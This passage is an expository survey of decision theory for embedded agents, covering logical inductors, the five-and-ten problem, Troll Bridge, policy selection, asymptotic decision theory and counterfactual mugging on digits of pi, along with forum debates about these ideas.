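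The definition also requires a trader's orders to change continuously with the price, because some sentences refer to their own prices. One such sentence amounts to "my price today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a trader should buy. Otherwise it is false and a trader should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price. If its orders change continuously, there is a price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells where it does neither.

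Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem prover. Their algorithm combines the orders of more and more traders each day into those of a single large trader, and then finds prices that this trader cannot profit from. Several useful properties follow from the criterion alone:

- The price of each sentence settles down over time, and the limiting prices obey the ordinary laws of probability.
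- If a fast program lists a sequence of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches $1, even if its proof is far too long to have appeared by then. Prices of refutable sentences likewise approach 0.
- If no efficient method predicts distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents before anyone computes the digit.
- The prices come to give accurate information about the inductor's own current prices.

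These are all long-run guarantees. The theorems do not specify how long the prices take to converge, and no computable bound on that time exists. One can also change the prices on finitely many days and still have a logical inductor. The algorithm is much too slow to use, and it does not choose which questions to work on. Garrabrant and colleagues call it a partial solution, and they leave open how well it answers questions about logically impossible situations, which arise when an agent considers an action that its code will not take.

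### Comparing actions by conditional expectation

The natural way to use a logical inductor for decisions is to do what EDT does, with the inductor's prices as probabilities. Let P be the prices on the day of the decision. The agent evaluates action *a* as

E(U | A = *a*) = Σ *u* × P(A = *a* and U = *u*) / P(A = *a*),

where the sum runs over the possible utilities *u*, and takes the action with the highest value. As with any EDT agent, the value is undefined for an action that has probability zero. The hope is that an inductor that has not yet worked out the agent's action will give each action a positive price.

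Early prices can imply conditional probabilities above 100%. If "A and B" costs 12 cents on a day when B costs 1 cent, the ratio would make the probability of A given B 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore cap conditional probabilities at 100%. They also prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a fixed sentence gives a logical inductor for the original axioms plus that sentence.

This theorem doesn't help with an action the agent never takes. If the axioms refute the added sentence, eventually no assignment of truth values agrees with everything the theorem prover has published. A trader's shares then can't be valued, so any prices satisfy the criterion.

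### A bet that never gets tested

Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* uses the five-and-ten problem to show how this agent can fail. The agent faces the problem once a day and takes the bill with the higher conditional expected utility. Before each new decision, the theorem prover outputs what the agent took the day before and what it received. Garrabrant shows that for some logical inductors, the agent takes the $5 every time, although one would expect it to learn to take the $10.

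His construction gives one trader most of the money in the market at the start. This trader uses conditional bets, which lapse if their condition turns out false. One can build such a bet out of ordinary shares. Here is an example with illustrative prices:

1. A share of "the agent takes the $10" costs 4 cents. The rich trader pushes the price of "the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing" up to 3.8 cents.
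2. The ratio of these prices is 95%. Given that the agent takes the $10, the market now puts the probability of getting nothing at 95%. If the remaining 5% is on getting $10, the conditional expected utility is 50 cents.
3. For each share of "takes the $10 and gets nothing" that the trader buys at 3.8 cents, it sells 0.95 shares of "takes the $10" at 4 cents. The purchase and the sale cancel exactly.
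4. The agent compares 50 cents with $5 and takes the $5.
5. Both sentences about taking the $10 are now false, so all of these shares are worthless. The trader has lost nothing and can do the same tomorrow.

The trader would lose heavily if the agent ever took the $10, but its own bets keep the agent from doing so. It also bets, correctly, that taking the $5 yields $5. Traders with more accurate estimates have too little money to move the price much, and they cannot build up more by betting against it, because their conditional bets also lapse when the agent takes the $5.

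The logical induction criterion doesn't prevent this. The sentence "the agent takes the $10 on day *n*" is refutable for every *n*, so its price approaches zero, as it should. The agent's estimate for the $10 is then a ratio of two prices that both approach zero, and the criterion barely constrains that ratio. Spurious proofs cause the same fault, but here it arises without one.

A commenter on the post replied that ideas from proof-based agents solve this example. If the inductor gives probability 1 to everything the theorem prover has published and to the simple logical consequences, it also gives probability 1 to the statement that taking the $10 yields $10. But the example is meant to stand for harder problems, in which the agent can't prove in time what its actions lead to and has to generalize from experience.

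Another reader suggested adding traders at each decision who bet that every action has at least some small probability. This would not bankrupt the rich trader, because a conditional bet loses money only if the agent takes the action, however likely the market thought the action was. The same reader asked whether one very rich trader is a realistic worry, and was told that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse, so researchers often have to consider the worst case. Garrabrant showed that a logical inductor can fail in this way, but not that all of them do.

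### Forced exploration

The most direct remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which, with some small probability ε, the agent ignores its estimates and picks an action at random. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent then occasionally takes the $10, so the rich trader loses its bets and the estimate improves. In the long run, the agent takes the $10 on all but a small proportion of days.

Exploration is risky because a single random action can be disastrous. An agent that explores once in a thousand decisions will act at random about a thousand times in a million decisions.

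A deeper problem is that an agent can now take an action either deliberately or by exploring, and the consequences can differ. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer might fail to predict a theft that happens only as a rare random experiment, or might see no point in punishing it. An applicant who learned from such experiments would conclude that stealing is profitable, even though the interviewer would not hire someone who stole as a matter of policy.

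Garrabrant makes the point with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the inductor is the predictor. The agent receives the bill it takes, plus a much larger bonus for being likely to take the $5. Suppose the bonus is $100 times the probability that the inductor assigns to "the agent takes the $5", and the agent explores on 2% of days by tossing a coin to choose between the two bills. An agent that normally takes the $5 receives about $104 a day, with $5 from the bill and $99 from the bonus. An agent that normally takes the $10 receives about $11 a day.

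The exploring agent ends up with the $11. The inductor can't predict on which days the agent will explore, so the bonus on those days is the same whichever bill the agent takes. Exploration therefore shows that taking the $10 is worth $5 more. The agent learns this and almost always takes the $10, and the bonus shrinks to about $1.

The same thing happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. If both start by cooperating, the opponent doesn't predict the agent's random defections, so they earn the agent 3 instead of 2, and the agent learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to predict this and defects as well, which leaves each with 1. To the agent, however, the opponent's behavior looks independent of its own.

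A predictor powerful enough to foresee each experiment would solve this problem, since an agent that took the $5 while exploring would then earn the bonus. Garrabrant uses such a predictor to set up his second obstacle, which concerns facts the agent has already computed.

But the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it knew that today was not an exploration day, it could treat today as a different kind of case and ignore what it had learned from exploring. *Embedded Agency* suggests keeping the agent uncertain by having it take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take. This is close to the chicken rule, except that near-certainty triggers it instead of proof.

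### Why some uncertainty is always there and does not help

One argument holds that real agents need no forced exploration because even an agent that knows its source code perfectly can't be certain that its hardware will run the code correctly. The agent would therefore never have to assign an action probability zero, and every conditional expectation would be defined.

This doesn't make the expectations sensible, as the earlier cosmic ray example showed. In the version in *Embedded Agency*, the agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits and made it insane. It therefore expects going right to turn out badly, however pleasant the right path is. If it always goes left for this reason, it is making a mistake.

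More evidence would not correct this mistake, because the agent's estimate is accurate, unlike the rich trader's, which was false but never tested. An onlooker watching many such agents would see that those who took the right-hand path did badly. The agent errs by using this correlation to judge what would happen if it went right with its circuits intact. Forced exploration would provide some relevant cases, but in those the agent would still be going right at random.

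Uncertainty about the situation doesn't protect an agent from spurious proofs either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can still find the usual spurious proof within that 95%, and so conclude that the $10 is worth less in the case that matters most. Dropping the assumption that the agent knows every theorem isn't enough either. An agent that knows every theorem must know its own action, but a more limited agent may also work it out.

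### Troll Bridge

So far, the agent's estimates have been bad because it had too little relevant experience. *Troll Bridge*, a post that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that rejects a good action because of a proof, regardless of its experience. Its setting resembles that of *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, where an action had high utility only if PA was consistent.

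An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll lives under the bridge and will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, dying in the explosion is worth −10, and taking a worse route through the stream is worth 0.

The agent is proof-based and takes the action for which PA proves the highest utility, choosing the stream in a tie. PA proves that the stream yields 0, so the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10.

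The argument is nearly the same as in the variant of the five-and-ten problem that modal UDT gets wrong. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10. If the agent crosses anyway, PA must also have proved that crossing yields 10. PA has then proved two values for an action the agent takes, so it is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10, and by Löb's theorem PA proves this.

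If PA is consistent, the agent takes the stream. A program that simply crossed would have received 10.

The post objects to the agent's certainty that crossing would make the bridge explode, not to its choice. The agent acts only on proofs, and PA can't prove its own consistency, so the agent can't prove that the bridge is safe. But one would expect it to be unsure what would happen if it crossed. Instead, it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

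### The version with probabilities

An agent that weighs risks ought to do better. If PA is very probably consistent, a small chance of an explosion should not keep the agent from crossing. With payoffs of 10 and −10, crossing has a higher expected payoff than the stream as long as the probability of an explosion is below one half.

Suppose, then, that the agent has probabilities that respect logic: every provable sentence has probability 1 and every refutable one has probability 0. It follows these rules in order:

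1. If the probability of crossing is 0, cross.
2. If the probability of not crossing is 0, do not cross.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expected utility, and do not cross if they are equal.

The first two rules are the chicken rule in terms of probability, and they ensure that the agent never has to divide by zero in the third. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule. The argument has the same shape as before:

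1. Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing yields −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Its conditional expected utility for crossing is −10, which is less than 0, so the third rule cannot be the reason. The agent must have crossed because of the first rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge.
4. So if the logic proves that crossing yields −10, this is true. By Löb's theorem, the logic proves it.

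The agent is then certain that crossing would cause an explosion, so it gives crossing an expected utility of exactly −10 and takes the stream. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion had a utility of only −0.000001, whereas a sensible gambler would cross unless she was almost certain of an explosion.

Making the agent cross in a tie only helps until one changes the troll to blow up the bridge after a tie as well. When a reader objected that the argument depends on such details of the agent's code, the post's general answer was that one can change the troll to match the agent. It would also be worrying if whether an agent acts sensibly depended so heavily on its default action.

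Exploration does not show the agent that the bridge holds, because crossing at random is also crossing for a dumb reason, and the corresponding troll blows up the bridge then too. If the agent has proved that crossing yields −10, it crosses only when it explores or because of the chicken rule, and it gets −10 in both cases. By Löb's theorem, it again proves that crossing yields −10.

According to the post, an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor might cross successfully for a long time, receiving 10 on each deliberate crossing. Then it would find the Löbian proof and stop. The post omits the details of this case. One objection is that a limited agent proves only finitely many sentences, so the ordinary Löb's theorem does not apply to it. A bounded version of the theorem might work instead, but someone would have to check that the agent's limits are large enough. A useful test would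 be to give most of the initial money to a trader that bets on crossing, the reverse of Garrabrant's rich trader, and see whether the agent still stops.

A simple learner that does no logical reasoning can also fail, since it may see only explosions when it explores. But if its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough, it crosses deliberately from the beginning and avoids this failure. The agents in Troll Bridge fail however high their initial estimate is, because the proof overrides it.

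This creates a dilemma about whether to use the chicken rule. An agent without the rule can prove that it will avoid an action and then avoid it because of the proof. But the rule gives the agent a way to take an action for no good reason, and the agent can come to believe that it would take the action only in that way.

### Is the agent wrong to refuse?

Some readers thought the agent's reasoning was sound. One summarized it as follows: if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so that its logic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge blows up, and the agent is better off not crossing.

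The reply was an example from chess. A player sees that she can move her queen into danger and force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger and that a poor player would bungle the rest of the attack, so she should not make the move. This reasoning seems backwards, because she should work out what the move leads to before deciding whether it is foolish.

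The other reader replied that a player whose skill varies from day to day has good reason to be careful after a foolish-looking move. The author conceded that it can be reasonable to expect further mistakes after such a move. The reasoning is still objectionable when it is circular, so that the move looks foolish only because the player expects to play badly after it, and the player expects to play badly only because the move is foolish.

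The author admitted that the proof-based agent might not be making this mistake, since it never acts without proof and so has an independent reason to stay off the bridge. The probabilistic agent can take calculated risks, and its only reason to think crossing is foolish is the circular argument, so the probabilistic version is the stronger objection.

Another commenter said that an onlooker who knows the agent's code and sees it start to cross should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion, but that the agent should not use the same inference to decide what to do. *Troll Bridge* makes a similar diagnosis when it compares the problem to the smoking lesion, a standard objection to EDT. Smoking is harmless in this example, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. EDT seems to recommend not smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Crossing the bridge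 is likewise evidence of a fault in the agent's logic. In both cases, the agent evaluates an action by adding it to what it knows, as if it had observed the action.

People also dispute whether the troll is fair. One commenter considered a troll that also punishes any crossing that provably turns out badly. With this troll, the Löbian argument works no matter how the agent evaluates its actions, as long as it doesn't expect something even worse from the stream. The author replied that this builds an answer to the disputed question into the problem. The problem counts against a theory only if that theory's supporters agree that the punished reasoning is bad. Supporters of proof-based agents don't always agree, and some therefore call the problem unfair.

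The same commenter suggested that the agent could decide that it is generally reasonable, cross, and stop thinking about the matter. This would work if the agent stopped before finding the Löbian proof, but it would then need a way to know which proofs to avoid, as in ASP.

A later post, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, rejects the step from "the agent has proved that crossing is bad" to "the agent does not cross". On this view, there is no single correct procedure for working out what would happen if an agent took an action it does not take. Agents may hold a wide range of beliefs about this, much as people may start with different probabilities, provided that the beliefs meet some consistency requirements. An agent could then prove the conditional about crossing and still expect to cross safely. If it crossed for that reason, it would not be using the chicken rule, and the original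 probabilistic troll would not blow up the bridge. The difficulty is finding requirements that exclude beliefs like the one about the worthless $10 without making the agent accept every conditional it can prove.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study whether agents preserve their own properties over time, for example when they could change how they make decisions. Löb's theorem creates serious obstacles for agents that must prove their actions good. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that these obstacles do not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch positive results for several versions of UDT. Probabilities can therefore help an agent trust its future self, but they don't help in Troll Bridge, because an agent that assigns probability 1 to every conditional it proves has no uncertainty left about those conditionals.

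## Choosing a policy from an earlier state of belief

The exploring agent in the last section earned $11 a day instead of about $104, because its experiments only showed what happens when it takes an action nobody expects. In October 2017, Demski asked whether an agent could explore in a way others can foresee. If a predictor knew that the agent would one-box today, even as an experiment, it would fill the opaque box, and the agent would learn what predictable one-boxing is worth.

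*Predictable Exploration*, his post on the idea, raises two problems. First, if the agent schedules its experiments with an easily predicted source of randomness, it can predict them. It then knows which action it will take, and its estimates for the other actions are as unreliable as before. Second, in games, an opponent who foresees that the agent will cooperate can defect, so the agent would learn to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

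To deal with games, Demski has the agent experiment with policies instead of actions. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly above its estimate of the probability that the opponent cooperates. If that estimate is correct, an opponent that cooperates with probability *q* gets about 1 + *q* under the payoffs used earlier, so the opponent does best to cooperate. Demski concedes that some simpler agents would defect anyway, and that a shrewd opponent might hold out for a more generous policy.

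An agent's experiment can be unpredictable from the beliefs it has early in its calculations, yet easy to predict for anyone who has calculated longer. The agent could therefore use its early beliefs to make its choices, including its choice of experiments. If it used them to choose actions directly, it would discard its later calculations. But it can use them to choose a policy that specifies how to act on the results of those calculations.

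### How policy selection works

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) develops this approach for an agent with a logical inductor. An ordinary Bayesian can be updateless by going back to its prior. Garrabrant pointed out in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that a logical inductor has no such prior, so policy selection uses an earlier stage of the inductor instead.

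The agent faces a series of decision problems, and in problem *n* it has time to run the inductor for *n* stages. Let P*ₙ* be the prices at stage *n*, and let *f* be a slowly growing function such as the logarithm. With logarithms to base 2, the early stage for problem 1,000,000 is about stage 20. The agent then does the following:

1. Run the inductor to stage *m* = *f*(*n*).
2. For each policy *p* on a finite list, use the prices P*ₘ* to estimate E(U(*x*) | *f*(*x*) = *m*, and the agent follows *p* in problem *x*).
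3. Select the policy with the highest estimate or, on rare occasions, a random one.
4. Run the inductor on to stage *n*, give P*ₙ* to the selected policy, and take the action it returns.

The estimate is about an unknown problem *x* because at stage *m* the number *n* may still be too long for the inductor to trade on sentences that mention it. This should do little harm, since the policy can use the true *n* later.

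A policy here is a program, and most of the useful ones are short because they use the inductor for the difficult reasoning. One example is "take the action with the higher expected utility according to P*ₙ*", which is the policy of the agent in the last section. Another is "one-box, whatever P*ₙ* implies about the box". The list of policies under consideration must grow so that it eventually includes the best one, but it must grow slowly. If most of the policies on it were new and poorly understood, the one with the highest estimate would usually be overestimated. With slow growth, a trader has time to identify the top policies and profit by betting against them until their prices are accurate.

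The estimates in step 2 are conditional expectations, so they have the weakness that Garrabrant's rich trader exploited, and the agent still has to explore. It chooses when to explore using sentences that refer to their own price at stage *f*(*n*). No trader can predict these sentences at that stage, but anyone who computes further can look up the price. The 2017 post *density zero exploration*, about another of Garrabrant's ideas, adds that the total amount of exploration must be infinite. If the agent explored with probability 2⁻ⁿ in problem *n*, it would expect to explore only once in total, and a rich enough trader could survive that.

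### The predictor's forecast, seen from an earlier stage

Demski sets up agent simulates predictor (ASP) for a logical inductor by giving the predictor time to compute P at stage *g*(*n*), which is less than *n*. The more probable the predictor considers one-boxing, the more money it puts in the opaque box, up to $1,000,000. An agent that chose its action with P*ₙ* would already know how much the box contained and would take both boxes.

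Suppose instead that *f*(*n*) is much smaller than *g*(*n*), so that the agent selects its policy before it can work out the prediction:

1. At stage *f*(*n*), the agent doesn't know what the box contains, but it knows that the predictor will compute for long enough to find out which policy it selects.
2. It therefore expects about $1,000,000 if its policy is always to one-box, and about $1,000 if its policy is always to take both boxes. It selects one-boxing.
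3. The predictor repeats the calculation, finds the same policy, and fills the box.
4. At stage *n*, the agent knows that the box is full. Its policy still prescribes one-boxing, so it gets the million.

The agent learns the connection in step 2 from its own experiments. When it tries a random policy, the predictor has computed past stage *f*(*n*) and can see which policy the agent is trying. The box is therefore full when the agent experiments with one-boxing, but it would not be if the agent explored at stage *n*.

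The best policy depends on the predictor's rule. If the amount in the box is proportional to the probability of one-boxing, each percentage point of two-boxing gains the agent $10 on average and costs it $10,000, so the agent does best by always one-boxing. If the predictor fills the box whenever the probability of one-boxing is at least 95%, the agent can one-box slightly more than 95% of the time and take both boxes otherwise, for an average of about $1,000,050.

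Slepnev objected to the game tree for ASP because a proof-based agent has never been uncertain about the prediction. A logical inductor was uncertain about it at an earlier stage, and policy selection uses that uncertainty. However, Demski claims only that the agent learns to one-box in the long run, over an endless series of such problems.

### What the other problems require

The five-and-ten problem requires only exploration, as in the last section. In a counterfactual mugging that uses a calculation instead of a coin toss, the agent pays if the calculation is too hard to finish by stage *f*(*n*).

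Demski's next example is an agent whose creator builds it to plant flowers but gives it an arbitrary utility function. The creator studies the code and runs the agent only if he can predict that it will plant them. Planting is a nuisance for the agent, but less bad than never existing. This works like ASP if the agent selects its policy before it can tell whether it exists, and if its utility function also covers worlds in which nobody runs it. It goes wrong if the agent starts with axioms about itself or with sensory data, because the agent can then infer at once that it exists and sees no reason to plant anything.

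In XOR blackmail, a blackmailer who can reliably predict the agent sends it a letter asking for money if exactly one of two things is true: a rare disaster has happened, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. An EDT agent that has read the letter wants to pay, because paying is evidence that there was no disaster. To predict the agent's response, the blackmailer has to simulate it reading the letter, even if the real agent never receives one. If the agent's policy is to refuse, the letter arrives only when there has been a disaster, and if its policy is to pay, the letter arrives only when there hasn't. The disaster is equally likely under both policies, so an agent that chooses its policy from its earlier beliefs refuses and keeps its money.

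Policy selection fails on Troll Bridge. In Demski's version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring, and the Löbian argument from the last section applies to the inductor at stage *f*(*n*). For large enough *n*, the inductor has found a proof by that stage that crossing is bad, so the agent stops crossing. A slower-growing *f* only delays this, because any *f* that keeps growing eventually reaches a stage where the inductor has such a proof.

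Demski had not checked this argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it. In a comment, Christiano suggested the test with a rich trader that bets on crossing. Demski replied that if the inductor gives every sentence probability 1 as soon as the theorem prover proves it, this trader is ruined once there is a proof that crossing is bad. He expected a similar result for inductors that come to believe proved sentences quickly rather than immediately, but agreed that someone should check.

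### How early the early stage should be

Demski calls policy selection "a dirty trick", mainly because it doesn't determine *f*. If stage *f*(*n*) is too late, the agent already knows the prediction when it selects its policy. No single *f* avoids this in every case, since a predictor might stop even earlier. But if stage *f*(*n*) is too early, the agent's beliefs are almost arbitrary, because the guarantees for logical inductors hold only in the long run.

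With a slower-growing *f*, the agent can handle weaker predictors and easier calculations, but it takes longer to arrive at sensible policies. If *f* is the base-2 logarithm, for example, the agent doesn't use the beliefs of stage 100 until problem 2^100, or roughly 10^30. We can therefore learn little about any agent that somebody might build from results about long-run behavior.

Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent could look for problems like ASP and counterfactual mugging at the beginning and decide then how to handle them. Demski answered that the agent's first beliefs would be too poor for it to recognise such problems. He also doubted that information divides neatly into facts to ignore and facts to use, so he has the agent choose how to respond to each piece of information.

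Richard Ngo proposed applying the method to itself. The agent would use its beliefs at stage *f*(*f*(*n*)) to decide how to use those at stage *f*(*n*), and then use those to decide how to use its beliefs at stage *n*. In the example with problem 1,000,000, it would use its stage 4 beliefs to decide how to use its stage 20 beliefs. Demski thought it better in principle to follow human intuitions about which facts an agent should be updateless about. He thought that if an AI ignored too much, it could give up control to beings that we don't think exist, because it took them seriously at an early stage. It could also miss chances to cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does if it ignored too little.

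Martín Soto agreed that extra levels can help in particular cases, and said he and others had tried them. But each level protects the agent from harmful knowledge only by giving more power to an earlier and sillier stage. He concluded that the problem has no general solution, because a solution would require knowing in advance exactly which information to take into account. This is a strong objection to Ngo's proposal, which still needs a choice of *f* and leaves the most important decision to the agent's least reliable beliefs.

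An agent using policy selection can choose the policy "think longer, then choose", which might help it avoid a bad early choice. In this respect, policy selection resembles UDT 2, an informal version of UDT in which the agent decides how long to think about its policy. Demski explains in his 2019 follow-up, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, that for this to work, the agent's early beliefs would at least have to reflect how poor they are, so that it didn't commit itself too soon. Ideally, they would also allow for everything that later calculations might reveal, but logical induction guarantees neither property.

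Another drawback is that once the agent has selected a policy, it can't keep thinking about which policy would be best. Some policies could partly make up for this, for example by using the inductor to predict what another fast policy would do, then doing the same. But whether the agent does this depends on the policy it happened to select.

### Why a short proof search does not do the same job

A proof-based agent could also stop early. Suppose that the agent in ASP uses PA and that the predictor, which again searches for proofs, also has the axiom that PA is consistent. Even in a very short search, the agent could prove that one-boxing would be easy for the predictor to foresee and would therefore earn $1,000,000. This proof wouldn't depend on whether the predictor's axioms are true, because the predictor only has to find a proof. The agent would find no proof of a higher payoff in that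 time, so it would one-box.

A comment under *Predictable Exploration* gives this example and explains that an agent which always stops so early does badly wherever a longer search would help. The agent needs to use the short search to choose a policy for the long one, which requires establishing that the predictor won't prove anything false about the agent. As in Slepnev's limited predictor problem, there is probably no proof length that is long enough for the agent to establish this but short enough for the predictor to follow what the agent does.

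A logical inductor can partly trust a system with stronger axioms. It can learn from past cases that the system gives correct answers within certain limits, without proving that the system is sound. An agent that is 99% sure of the predictor has enough reason to one-box, because the possible gain is large. The agent may therefore reach a stage where it trusts the predictor but has not yet computed the prediction. The comment describes this as quite likely but offers no proof.

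### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT), developed in late 2016, also solves ASP with a logical inductor, but doesn't select its policy at an earlier stage. The forum member Diffractor revised the theory in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018). Its central notion is the embedder, a model of the decision problem with an empty slot for the agent. One can put any strategy in the slot and see what utility results.

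The agent has a finite list of embedders and a finite list of strategies. In each problem, it does the following:

1. Put ADT itself into each embedder. Discard the embedder if the expected utility differs from the utility expected in reality by more than a small tolerance, which shrinks over time. Diffractor calls this the reality filter.
2. For each remaining embedder, estimate what an agent would get by copying whichever strategy does best in it.
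3. Adopt the embedder with the highest estimate, and copy the best strategy for it.

If an embedder predicts better results than the agent actually gets, the reality filter removes it. The agent doesn't need to explore, because it can always run an embedder on a strategy it has never used.

In ASP, the correct embedder uses the strategy it is given for both the choice and the prediction. "Always one-box" then yields $1,000,000 and "always take both" yields $1,000, so an agent that has learned to use this embedder one-boxes even if it knows that the box is full. But ADT doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging. One suggested fix is to use less computing power to select the strategy than to run it, but this again leaves open how much less to use.

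ADT fails when the list of embedders is infinite. Suppose pressing a button always gives the agent an electric shock, but for each number *k*, the list includes an embedder in which the shocks stop after *k* presses and every later press is rewarded. After any number of shocks, there is still an embedder in which the next press is the first to be rewarded, so the optimistic agent presses again. ADT also handles only single decisions, not plans that involve several decisions.

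Diffractor disproves the original theory's theorem that an agent which copies the best strategy in an embedder does at least as well as every strategy on its list. Suppose the agent wins if it makes the same move as an opponent that chooses left or right with the same probabilities as the agent. Always moving left and always moving right both win every time, so the agent has no reason to prefer either and mixes them equally. Its opponent does the same, and their moves match only half the time. The original theory also relied on restrictive assumptions, such as that a small change in a strategy has only a small effect on its payoff. These assumptions excluded even the task of predicting a sequence of bits.

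Demski had argued in *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* (2017) that two ADT agents crash when they play chicken against each other. In one embedder, the "spoofer", the opponent reacts to whatever strategy is in the slot, so it learns to swerve if that strategy is never to swerve. The spoofer passes the reality filter because it describes the real situation when ADT is in the slot. Never swerving gets the best outcome in the spoofer, so both players adopt this embedder and neither swerves. Demski suggested testing each embedder with the strategy that the agent ends up choosing, but suspected that this might make ADT lose ASP.

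Diffractor replied that the reality filter would remove the spoofer, because the spoofer keeps predicting a win and the crashes would prove it wrong. One of ADT's inventors answered that the spoofer he had in mind always passes the filter, but he conceded that it violates the original theory's assumption about small changes.

In *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018), Diffractor reports that Chicken is a counterexample to his own conjecture that ADT does as well as an agent that knows the correct embedder. With two particular embedders on its list, ADT never settles on either and sometimes crashes into itself. His remedy is a stricter filter, which compares the utility of putting an action into an embedder with the utility expected if ADT itself takes that action. When the two differ, the filter penalizes the embedder in proportion to how likely ADT is to use it, so unreliable estimates about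 embedders that ADT almost never uses do little harm.

Diffractor proves that, with this filter, ADT's average shortfall relative to an agent that copies the best strategy in the correct embedder shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that the correct embedder is on the finite list and passes the filters, and that the inductor learns the relevant payoffs. It is hard to guarantee that the correct embedder passes. If the agent keeps adding embedders to its list, the tolerances have to shrink faster, and the filters may then reject the correct embedder along with the wrong ones.

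## Bets on mathematical facts: the logical coin

An agent that uses policy selection pays in a counterfactual mugging over a calculation only if the calculation is too hard for its early stage. In September 2009, a month after Dai introduced UDT, Nesov raised the separate question of whether the agent should still pay when it already knows the answer. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, he replaced the coin with a digit of pi. Omega has found that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8, which is even, so it asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid on an even digit.

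An agent that hasn't calculated the digit has no reason to favor either parity, so it gives each a probability of ½. Paying is then worth $4,950, just as with the ordinary coin. But once the agent has calculated that the digit is even, the case in which it would receive the $10,000 is contradictory, because the 10,000th digit of pi could not have been odd in the way that a coin that landed tails could have landed heads.

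### The argument for paying and the objection

In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), Slepnev developed a problem of Dai's into an argument for paying. An AI has to write a program P that will face the mugging over the millionth digit. The AI can't calculate the digit, but P will be able to, and the AI gets whatever P earns.

1. All that matters about P is whether it pays when Omega asks.
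2. If P pays, the AI gains $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If P refuses, the AI gets nothing either way. Choosing P therefore amounts to accepting or refusing a bet on the digit.
3. The AI gives each parity a probability of ½ and is willing to bet at those odds.
4. It therefore writes a program that pays, even if that program will have a proof that the digit is even.
5. An AI that keeps running is its own successor. If it would refuse after calculating the digit, it now has a reason to replace itself with a program that pays.
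6. An AI that is reflectively consistent, meaning that it has no reason to replace its own way of deciding, must therefore pay too.

Slepnev concluded that such an AI seems to need a "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it goes on using forever. He found this startling, because the decision looks absurd to P:

1. P can prove that the digit is even.
2. The digit's being odd is therefore impossible, and nobody anywhere receives the $10,000.
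3. For a program with enough computing power, the parity of the millionth digit is as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4.
4. P is therefore paying $100 because 2 + 2 = 4, to benefit the inhabitants of worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

These two arguments address different questions. In the comments, Slepnev said that logical priors are very likely the right answer if the question is what kind of AI to write. He thought Dai was asking which decision theory to follow oneself, which seemed to him a much harder question.

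Some readers saw no difference between a digit and a coin. One imagined a fact about the world locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem, so that not knowing the fact feels just like not knowing the answer. Another reader thought the two differ because an ordinary observation tells a UDT agent where it is among a fixed collection of possible worlds, which doesn't change how well each policy does across the collection. A calculation can reveal something about the collection itself, which may change a policy's value. This reader tentatively concluded that the AI should not pay. The distinction seems right, but it doesn't refute step 5, since before the calculation the AI still prefers a successor that pays.

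In Dai's original problem, one AI wants paperclips, another wants staples, and the digit decides which of them is in control. A reader suggested that the paperclip AI should give up some paperclips for a much larger number of staples because, in a large enough universe, the roles are reversed elsewhere, and staple AIs that reason the same way produce real paperclips there. This argument doesn't require the AI to care about impossible worlds, but the reader conceded that it works only if the AIs' goals are independent of the digit.

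### What Omega has to work out

Step 2 of Slepnev's argument assumes that Omega can tell whether P would pay. When the digit is odd, Omega has to determine what P would do if it were even. But P checks the digit itself, and any faithful run of P finds that it is odd. One commenter concluded that the problem is not well defined. Slepnev agreed that Omega also has to reason about an impossible case, and said that stating the problem now looked about as hard as solving it.

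The difficulty disappears if Omega only asks what P would do on being told that the digit is even, because one can run a program on a false message. For an agent that calculates the digit itself, Nesov proposed that Omega edit the agent's program. The 10,001st digit is 5, so in a mugging over that digit the agent is in the case where it might win. Omega finds where the program tests whether the digit is odd, replaces the result "true" with "false", and runs the rest. This involves no contradiction, because the edited program is just a different program. If the agent hands over money only when the digit is odd, the edited program hands over nothing, and the agent doesn't get the $10,000.

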